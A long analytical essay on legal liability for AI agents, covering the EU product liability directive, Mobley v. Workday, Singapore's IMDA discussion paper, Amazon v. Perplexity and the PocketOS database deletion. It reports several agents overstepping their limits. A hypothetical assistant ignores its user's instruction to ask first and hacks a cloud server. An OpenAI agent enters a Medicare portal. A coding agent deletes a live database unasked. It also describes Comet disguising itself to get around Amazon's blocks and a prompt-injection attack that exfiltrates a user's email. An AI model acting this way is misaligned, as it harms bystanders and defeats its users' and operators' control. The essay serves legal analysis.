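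The injured person can claim the full amount from any manufacturer liable for the damage, and the manufacturers then divide the cost among themselves. Small software firms get some protection at that stage. If a large company built Velling's agent into its own hotel software, the two could agree in advance that the large company would not seek to recover its losses from Velling.

Claimants also get help proving their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It must make the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Velling's documentation under the AI Act could therefore determine whether the firm wins or loses a case.

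All this does little for the people whom Velling's agent ranks. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for such purposes, and only natural persons can claim. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. An applicant whom the agent rejected because of her age has lost a salary and suffered discrimination, and both fall outside the directive. She could claim for the loss of personal files, such as family photographs, if the agent deleted them.

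The directive would do more in the case of Hugo's agent, because it protects private property such as a kitchen floor. If the vendor put one like it on the market after 9 December, the customer could argue that an agent that tells people to keep running a leaking boiler is defective. She would still have to persuade a court that wrong advice is a defect in the software, since the directive does not treat information in itself as a product.

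A rejected applicant who claims discrimination must rely on equality law, which in Europe is mainly directed at the employer. She would normally sue the hotel, which did not design the scoring and may not know how it works. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

American courts are considering whether she could sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems, and was rejected every time. One rejection came within an hour of an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

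Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that federal discrimination law did not apply to it. That law applies to employers, but defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it functions they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The court found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because he claimed that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than mechanically applying the employer's criteria. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, since he had not shown that it found workers for employers.

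Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable. Her answer puts legal responsibility on the party that controls the scoring. Velling's contracts and the European directive mostly fail to do this.

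The ruling decided only which claims could proceed. Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed because he had not adequately alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The remaining case is mainly about disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. In May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that common evidence could show whether the system had such an impact, whatever weight each employer gave its recommendations. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, but the order did not end private lawsuits.

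The case widened on 22 June 2026, when Lin let claims under California's discrimination statute proceed, partly because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), she relied on *Raines* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court made an employer's agent directly liable for its own conduct. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

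On 10 November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes and asked Lin to disband the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. It also claims that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

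Workday's argument about configuration has some force. If a hotel wrote its own scoring rules and Velling's agent merely applied them, the hotel would be the natural defendant. But Velling's customers only paste in a job description, and Velling and the model determine what the score means, which is much closer to the delegation that Lin described.

Even so, Velling might be too small to sue under some of these laws. In *Raines*, the California court limited direct liability to agents with at least five employees, so a three-person vendor would be exempt. The federal statutes count the employer's staff, with a minimum of fifteen, or twenty for age claims, so their wording would cover Velling if it worked for a large enough hotel. Velling could still cite an earlier appeals decision that protected individual supervisors partly because they had limited resources, though Lin thought that concern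 was irrelevant to a company like Workday.

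## A household assistant that harms strangers: Singapore's worked example

Velling's hotels at least have a contract with Velling, but a stranger harmed by someone's household agent usually has no contract with anyone in the supply chain. The person who started the agent may also have done nothing careless. IMDA's working group tested Singapore's law on a case of this kind.

Alice uses a personal assistant from a vendor, Company Y. The agent operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also state that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document containing her name, phone number and the details of a credit card with a payment limit. A cloud company, Z, hosts the document. With every new task, Alice tells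 the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase.

Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get it, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other people's documents public. Some of those people lose money to identity theft. In its reasoning log, the agent classified the break-in as a high-impact step that required Alice's permission, but also recorded that she was asleep and the class might soon be full. Z and the strangers want compensation.

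IMDA issued the paper on 20 May 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026). The paper covers only private law and makes no policy recommendations. It leaves out criminal law and data protection, so it does not consider whether anybody committed a crime or who must tell the strangers about the leak. The working group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, though the paper does not attribute its views to their employers. The paper lists no consumer association among the group's members, which matters because it reports a "general sentiment" on questions that divide vendors from their customers.

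### User or deployer

The group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer as well as a user, because she had set the agent's goals and constraints, but generally favored treating her only as a user. The paper's only stated reason, in a footnote, is that this accords with the EU AI Act's exception for personal, non-professional activity.

That is a weak reason, because the EU exception depends on the purpose of an activity, while the argument for calling Alice a deployer was about control. The paper also doesn't divide users from deployers where the Act does. It defines deployers as those who use agents for "enterprise-level purposes", and end users as individuals who use them for professional or personal purposes. Marta, who is very likely a deployer under EU law once she resells chairs every month, could still be a user in Singapore's scheme.

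The argument from control deserved more attention. An annex to the paper lists what deployers may control, including the data an agent can reach, what it may do with them, and the procedures for human oversight. Alice did each of these on a small scale when she shared one document, chose a card with a payment limit and told the agent to ask first. But she had no staff to watch the agent overnight and no practical way to test whether it would obey her. Those limits are a better reason to class her as a user than the fact that her purpose was private. This reasoning would not protect everyone who uses an agent at home, since a skilled hobbyist who builds one and gives it unrestricted access to a server has far more control than Alice.

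Whether Alice counts as a user or a deployer would make little difference in a negligence claim, because a court would look at what she did and could have done. It could matter a great deal under strict liability. The paper's example of a group that might have to pay without proof of fault is the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. If Alice were a deployer, she could owe the strangers compensation however careful she had been.

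### What each party could have done

The group started from what each party controls and asked what precautions that control made reasonable.

| Party | What it controls | Reasonable measures in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and the model's built-in guardrails | Train the model to follow instructions, guard against illegal or harmful acts, and disclose remaining weaknesses |
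| Tool supplier | The software that carries out the agent's clicks and typing | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful |
| Company Y, the vendor | The agent's design, tools, security and approval features | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts, add safeguards if it does not, provide oversight features, and disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions, approvals and monitoring | Tell the agent to ask first and watch what it does |
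| Z, the cloud company | Little in relation to the agent, beyond its own defences | Take standard security measures, and perhaps keep agents out |
| The strangers | Where they keep their documents | None |

The tool supplier is the easiest to excuse, because its software correctly executed the actions the model selected. It might be harder to excuse if the agent had broken in through a website that should have been on a blocklist.

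Z is in a weaker position than an ordinary victim because agents were already using its systems. The group asked whether such a company should guard against agents, for example with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from machines. The answer may depend on whether the company knew about the agents or wanted them there, and courts may expect more of companies as agents become common. If Z fell below the expected standard, its compensation could be reduced, and it might also owe the strangers money.

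Most of the useful precautions fall to the model developer and Y, because only they could run the agent through thousands of tasks and count how often it goes ahead without asking. The paper suggests that model developers disclose this "human confirmation rate", along with other gaps in how well a model follows instructions. If Y had passed this figure on, Alice would have had some basis for deciding whether to leave the agent unattended at night.

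### The reasonable non-technical user

Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Members of the group thought dividing users by technical skill would be unwieldy, so they proposed a single standard for a general-purpose agent sold to the public, based on what a "reasonable non-technical user" would likely do. A court could still adjust the standard to the person, much as the law distinguishes between executive and non-executive directors, and might expect more of a security engineer than of Alice.

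Alice seems to meet this standard. The paper lists her instruction to ask first among the reasonable measures, and she repeated it with every task. It also lists monitoring, but the group questioned how much to expect. An agent that can do almost anything on a computer may go wrong at any point, so effective monitoring could mean constant monitoring. That burden grows with each additional task, and a user who has to stay up until midnight to watch an agent book a class gains little from delegating the booking.

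On 6 November 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026), the government's technology agency and IMDA issued joint advice on personal agents. *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) reports that the advice tells users not to "rely solely on chat instructions", since agents may not follow them consistently. It also tells them to set limits in the settings of the apps involved, withhold credit card details and monitor agents as they browse. Alice did none of these things. The advice is not law, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful user does. On that view, the instruction that looked reasonable in May would no longer be enough.

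Following the advice would probably not have saved Z. Tighter settings on Alice's own accounts would not have kept the agent out of a server she had never authorised it to enter. A setting that confined it to approved websites might have helped, if Y offered one. The advice on what to do after an incident would make a better legal duty. Users should stop the agent, disconnect the affected accounts, save the activity records before deleting anything suspicious, and notify anyone affected. Alice could do all of this at breakfast, and the records would help the strangers prove their case.

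### How a negligence claim could fail

Z and the strangers would first have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. The Singapore Court of Appeal set out the test in *Spandeck Engineering (S) Pte Ltd v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007). The harm must be factually foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough (proximity), and there must be no policy reason against imposing a duty. The same test applies to purely financial losses, which make up much of the damage here. The group generally agreed that harm to Z and the strangers was foreseeable, but proximity is a serious obstacle. Y has never dealt with the strangers, and a duty to them would look like a duty to the world at large. Ang explains in *Pillars of Strength* that the Court of Appeal addresses concerns about open-ended liability at the proximity stage.

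The opposing argument is that companies build agents for use at scale, and people already expect companies to fix security holes in what they sell. Some members added that whoever controls how an agent runs ought to have its potential victims in mind. This is persuasive against Y and the model developer. A narrower approach to proximity could perversely make it easiest for Z to establish a duty against Alice, the person least able to control the agent, because she is probably Z's customer, which would make theirs the closest relationship in the case.

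Breach depends on facts that the hypothetical leaves open. The case against Y is strong if Y never tested what its agent does when a user doesn't answer, and weak if Y tested this thoroughly and the agent always waited. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everybody in the chain had taken reasonable care, because guardrails for general-purpose agents remain imperfect.

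Causation is harder for an outsider to prove. The agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions. The reasoning log appears to help Alice because it records the agent registering her instruction and overriding it, which suggests that better wording would have made no difference. But such logs are not always reliable. Claimants may also struggle to obtain a vendor's code, and even with full access they would find no agreed measure of how much training data a model needs to be properly trained. Some members thought courts could cope by developing the ordinary rules on evidence and shared fault. Others considered the problem uniquely difficult.

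The last obstacle is remoteness. A defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach, even if the exact way the harm came about was not. The paper illustrates this with a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that the agent might lose people money. By the same reasoning, the break-in at Z would be only how a familiar type of harm occurred. Yet in Alice's case, the paper considers it arguable that hacking was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant meant for daily activities.

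The two passages are hard to reconcile. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. If it says "financial loss", nearly everything an agent does is foreseeable, and if it says "identity theft after an assistant hacks a cloud company", almost nothing is. Some members argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so people who build or use them have foreseen even unexpected behaviour. The group answered that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody defined the type of harm more narrowly.

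The claimants' argument has become stronger since the group met. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The Australian government made this public in September, and since then no vendor can plausibly call a break-in during an ordinary task unthinkable. A non-technical user may never have heard of it, so the same harm could be foreseeable for Y but too remote for Alice.

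Z might try to avoid these difficulties by treating the break-in as Alice's own act. The paper accepts that the law can treat an agent's act as a person's own when the agent follows that person's instructions, but Alice's agent went against hers. The closest Singapore precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), about cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs made at roughly 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The court held the trades binding because the relevant state of mind was that of the programmer when he wrote the software, and he had not known of the mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error. Both approaches are difficult to apply to Alice's case. Nobody at Y wrote a rule about what the agent should do at midnight when a class was filling up, and the working group worried that whoever controls an agent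 could escape liability by pointing to the lack of such a rule.

If the claim fails at any stage, the victims of identity theft bear the loss. They cannot insure themselves or raise prices, as Z can, and their only choice was where to keep their documents.

### Paying without proof of fault

Singapore's existing rules on strict liability do not fit agents well. *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868 about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, makes landowners liable when something dangerous escapes from their land. Some members found the idea of an escape useful for agents that behave unexpectedly, but others hesitated to call an agent dangerous. Singapore's product liability rules cover only narrow categories, such as consumer goods that fail safety standards. Unlike the EU's new directive, they do not cover losses from AI.

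A strict regime would therefore need new law, and the group cautioned against passing product liability legislation without further study. The government has not announced any such legislation. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November that confidence in agents depends partly on knowing who is accountable for them. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the work she described concerns technical standards and ways to verify an agent's identity and authority.

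The group sketched how strict liability might work. A defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the vendor and any deployer, would share liability, and a claimant could sue any of them for the loss. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves, partly according to how much control each had. Because settling those shares would involve complicated technical evidence and could take years, the law could name one company to pay first and recover the others' shares later.

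Suppose the break-in costs Z $300,000 and forty strangers $5,000 each, a total of $500,000. To sue in negligence, each stranger would need expert evidence that could easily cost more than the $5,000 they lost. If Y had to pay first, the strangers could have their money while Y and the model developer argued about their shares of the liability. If Y had 100,000 subscribers, it could cover the entire loss by charging each of them $5.

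Choosing who pays first is harder than the sketch makes it look. The paper proposes choosing by financial capability or by proximity, but these criteria may point to different companies. Y is closest to Alice, but if Y were as small as Velling, it would go bankrupt before paying the strangers. The model developer can afford to pay, but it may know nothing about Alice or Y's product. Compulsory insurance for vendors would be one answer, but the paper leaves insurance for later work.

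Members worried that companies would stay out of the market if they faced unlimited claims for harm that can spread widely from a single agent. The paper lists several ways to narrow the regime. A cap of $250,000 would leave half the loss in this case uncompensated. Limiting strict liability to high-risk uses would exclude Alice, since she was booking a class. The paper also mentions limiting liability to "one-hop" or "two-hop" harm, without defining the terms. On a natural reading, Z, the cloud company, is one step from the agent and the strangers are two, so a one-hop limit would compensate Z but not the people whose identities were stolen. Restricting the regime to agents sold to consumers fits the problem best, because consumers are the buyers with the least power to negotiate or test.

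The other main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Users might supervise their agents less if they never had to pay. Vendors might invest less in testing if careful and careless companies owed the same. Some members replied that even careful companies should be liable, because they released their agents knowing them to be unpredictable.

The reply answers the worry about vendors well, particularly if the companies divide the cost according to what each did, so that a vendor with good tests and guardrails pays a smaller share. It does not deal with users. The simplest solution for them is to keep fault-based liability alongside the strict regime. Someone who told an agent to get into Z's servers by any means would still have to pay, while Alice would not.

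The group also discussed a less drastic option, reversing the burden of proof. A court could presume that a vendor's carelessness caused the harm unless the vendor produced tests and logs showing otherwise. This would put the duty to explain on the company that holds the evidence and reward good record-keeping. The strangers would still get nothing if Y had done everything it reasonably could.

### Where disclaimers should stop

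Y's terms state that Alice is responsible for everything the agent does. The group feared that every company in the chain would use such a clause, passing the risk down to the user, who cannot pass it on. Members asked whether there should be a limit to how far a company can avoid responsibility for bad outcomes by warning that they are possible.

Singapore already limits how far a business can exclude its liability by contract. It adopted the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act in 1993, as Booysen (2016) recounts in *Twenty Years (and More) of Controlling Unfair Contract Terms in Singapore*. Singapore Legal Advice's *Unfair Contract Terms Act* explains that a business cannot exclude liability for negligence that causes death or personal injury. For other losses, such as the cost of identity theft, an exclusion must be reasonable. Y might go further and require Alice to reimburse it for whatever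 Z and the strangers recover. Under section 4 of the UK Parliament's *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* (1977), a consumer need not reimburse another party for its negligence unless the clause is reasonable. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects courts and regulators to scrutinise broad disclaimers and thinks some may not hold up.

The strangers never agreed to Y's terms, so the contract cannot take away their claims. But the paper suggests that a disclaimer may still affect whether Y owed a duty of care, or how far that duty extended. That makes sense for Alice, who could read the warning and decide not to use the agent, but little sense for people who had never heard of Y.

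The group distinguished between disclaiming a risk and disclosing it. It wanted vendors to describe what their agents can and cannot do in language that users understand, without overstating their reliability. This is difficult for a general-purpose agent because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. But a warning that agents "may sometimes take unexpected actions" gives Alice nothing to act on, whereas learning that the agent sometimes stops asking for permission when the user is asleep would have led her to turn it off at bedtime.

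The official joint advice from November repeats the vendors' position, telling people that they remain responsible for what their agents do and may be liable for it, depending on the circumstances. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) reports that the advice also tells users not to instruct an agent to get around paywalls or login requirements, which suggests a better place to draw the line. A vendor should be able to leave the consequences of such an instruction with the user who gave it, but not the consequences of an agent going ahead without asking when the user told it to ask first.

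## A shopping agent and the site that refused it: Amazon v. Perplexity

Alice's agent entered Z's servers after she had told it to ask first. In Amazon v. Perplexity, customers wanted the agent on Amazon's site, but Amazon did not. Two American courts had to decide whether the customer or the company that made the agent was using Amazon's computers, and in 2026 they gave opposite answers.

Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, launched a web browser called Comet in July 2025. It runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find a product and buy it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the pages in the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries them out, so Amazon receives every click from the customer's computer, under the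 customer's login.

### What Amazon demanded

Amazon had already objected to an earlier Perplexity product. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) recounts that in November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had reached terms.

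Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025. Every browser sends websites a short label, the user-agent string, and Comet sent the same one as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a person shopping. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates Amazon's first technical block to 19 August. Amazon says Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label.

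The letter demanded that Comet stop presenting itself as Chrome, that its agent identify itself, and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon's conditions of use already required agents to identify themselves and restricted them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). A customer who had the Assistant buy something while logged in therefore broke both rules, probably without having read them.

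A distinct label identifying the agent would also have let Amazon block it. Amazon said in a public statement that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. It compared Comet to a food delivery app, which has to accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity refused, and Amazon sued on 4 November.

### Whose permission counted

Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 in a year as a result can sue. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is similar, but defines access more broadly.

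According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so software acting for customers may open their accounts just as they may. Amazon cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it also sent promotional messages through Facebook to their friends, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' consent could not authorise access that Facebook had revoked.

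On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit is pending. Days earlier she had indicated the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon easily showed the $5,000 in losses, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

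The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that Chesney also refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's losses, a figure Perplexity had based on its own market valuation.

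Chesney rejected the argument about inherited permission, at least at this early stage, but her short order assumed that Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon's site. *Power Ventures* concerns a company that enters somebody else's system with a user's consent. If the customer was the one using the site, Perplexity needed no permission at all.

### Who was using the site

The injunction had little, if any, practical effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold by 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

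When three judges heard the appeal in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop at once if somebody cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer, so the customer could not be the only one accessing the site. Amazon also quoted Perplexity's description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity said the Assistant was software with no intentions beyond what the customer directed it to do, and compared it to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

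On 4 August the court sided with Perplexity. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) read "whoever" in the federal statute to mean people and companies. The Assistant is neither, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. The judge then asked whether Perplexity had used it as a tool to get in. Supreme Court precedent treats access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's system merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The customer accessed the site, with the Assistant's help. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason.

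Smith added that courts must read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute. If Perplexity were an intruder, its customers could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding it. So holding the vendor responsible would not necessarily have protected the user, at least under a law aimed at hackers.

The judges confined their ruling to the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether, on other facts, a vendor might control an agent so closely that the vendor itself enters the site. They distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overruling it, partly because the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. A vendor that itself enters a site still cannot rely on its customers' permission once the platform has told it to stop, and the theory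 of inherited permission is no stronger than it was in March.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit went back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims with more evidence.

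### Where the agent runs, and who can change it

A vendor that accesses a site is much like a company that sends its own staff there. It needs the owner's permission, must leave when told to, and may have to pay for the owner's losses, even though a customer gave the order. If the customer is the one accessing the site, the vendor is closer to a browser maker, whose duties mostly concern the quality of its product. In both cases, the purchase would very probably bind the customer.

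The Ninth Circuit's answer depends heavily on how Comet is built. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and stored customers' Amazon passwords there, customers would type the same request and receive the same parcel. But Perplexity's machines would be logging in to Amazon, and the company would look much more like Power Ventures. The older "Buy with Pro" feature was an even clearer case of access by the company, because it used Perplexity's own accounts. A person who installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on a home computer and logs it in to Amazon is at the opposite end of the range.

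| Arrangement | Who holds the Amazon login | Who can change how the agent behaves | Who is accessing Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy with Pro" | Perplexity, in its own accounts | Perplexity | Almost certainly Perplexity |
| Comet moved to Perplexity's servers (imagined) | Perplexity, for the customer | Perplexity | Probably Perplexity |
| Comet as it is | The customer's computer | Perplexity, through updates | The customer, according to the Ninth Circuit |
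| OpenClaw at home | The user's computer | The user | The user |

Amazon's argument about cutting the connection would blur the difference between the last two rows. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla browser specialist, points out that Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons. It could instead build a weaker model into the browser, which would keep shopping without any connection to Perplexity's servers, and Amazon would probably object just as much. The argument would also cover an OpenClaw user who rents a model through an API. That agent stops when the API connection fails, yet it would be odd to say that the model developer had gone shopping on Amazon.

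The path of the traffic is not a reliable test either. According to the same post, nothing in the technology prevents a vendor from sending unrequested commands to a customer's browser. The traffic would still come from the customer's computer, but the vendor would be directing it. This may be the kind of control that the Ninth Circuit left for another case.

Comet differs from OpenClaw most clearly in who can change the agent. If Amazon's account of August 2025 is right, Perplexity changed how the Assistant behaved for its customers within a day. None of those customers could have done that, and few would have known which label their browser was sending. Someone running OpenClaw can edit the code and choose the label. If they disguise the agent as Chrome, that is their own decision, and there may be no vendor for Amazon to write to.

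Dividing the conduct between the parties would be more accurate than attributing all of it to one of them. The customer chose to shop at Amazon and to use an agent, while Perplexity chose how the agent presented itself and how well it resisted attack. The CFAA doesn't allow for such a division because the only question under it is who accessed the computer. Other areas of law could hold each party responsible for its own choices, and the Ninth Circuit left that possibility open. The EU's rule that agents must identify themselves would not have settled this dispute, because the Assistant was dealing with Amazon's computers rather than its staff.

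The court's reasoning could also leave nobody responsible. If Alice's agent had broken into an American server, the agent could not have violated the CFAA, because it is not a person. Alice would not have violated it either, because the statute covers only intentional access and she did not intend the break-in. The vendor might not be liable if its servers never contacted the victim's. The Assistant, by contrast, was doing what its users had asked, which makes it much more convincing to treat the software as their tool.

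An agent that follows its user's instructions may still expose that user to legal claims. Smith noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its customer terms. In a comment published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asked how clearing Perplexity affects its users, and whether Amazon could bring claims against them instead. He also expects courts to look more closely at what vendors do to help their users. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the company also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. A vendor becomes the responsible party somewhere between that company and a browser maker, but Goldman calls the line undefined and currently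 invisible.

Amazon is unlikely to sue shoppers one by one. Restricting their accounts would be easier, but it would punish them for how the agent identifies itself, which only Perplexity could change. This is a strong reason to make vendors responsible for identifying their agents, whether the user or the vendor is considered to be accessing the site.

### Blocking agents that customers want

Perplexity objects that, under such a duty, platforms would use the label to shut out competitors. On appeal, it argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have commercial interests to protect, since it launched its own agentic products in 2025 and took in $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of that year. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable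 kettle can ignore every sponsored listing. Smaller browsers also have an honest reason to send Chrome's label, as Vivaldi and Brave mostly do, because some websites work badly for browsers they do not recognise.

Amazon replies that it is protecting its customers. It argues in its letter that the Assistant may miss the best price or delivery option, and that Perplexity's terms give Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also cites reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or image and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden text on the page led the agent to hand over the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail.

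Amazon's complaint about a worse shopping experience is weak, because people choose Comet knowing that they are giving up Amazon's version. The security complaint deserves more weight, since a hijacked agent inside a logged-in account can spend the customer's money. But the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence thin. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity says that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with them. Some of the danger also comes from Amazon's own site, where a seller could hide instructions in a product photograph.

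Neither side should get everything it wants. If a platform must admit every agent, it cannot keep out a dangerous one. If it may refuse any agent that identifies itself, vendors have good reason to disguise theirs, and Amazon's customers may end up with only Amazon's agent. A workable compromise would require vendors to label their agents, and allow a dominant platform to refuse a labelled agent only for a security reason that it also applies to its own. Judging those reasons would be difficult because no defence against prompt injection is complete, but a regulator could at least run the same attacks against the refused agent and the platform's own. A small shop could still refuse all agents, because its customers can easily buy elsewhere.

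## What each party could see and stop: a deleted database and the measurements

Amazon spent months trying to keep an unwanted agent out of its store, whereas PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, was using the agent that deleted its database in nine seconds.

On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes. It came from Anysphere's coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It used an access key that PocketOS had created for a different purpose but that also allowed deletions. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just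 Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

The backups stored with the volume disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By 27 April Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

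Railway gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It conceded that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion sent by software through its API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered, and Anthropic had not yet answered Live Science's request for comment when *'I violated every principle I was given'* was published. The public record therefore rests mainly on Crane and Railway, who each had reason to stress the other's mistakes.

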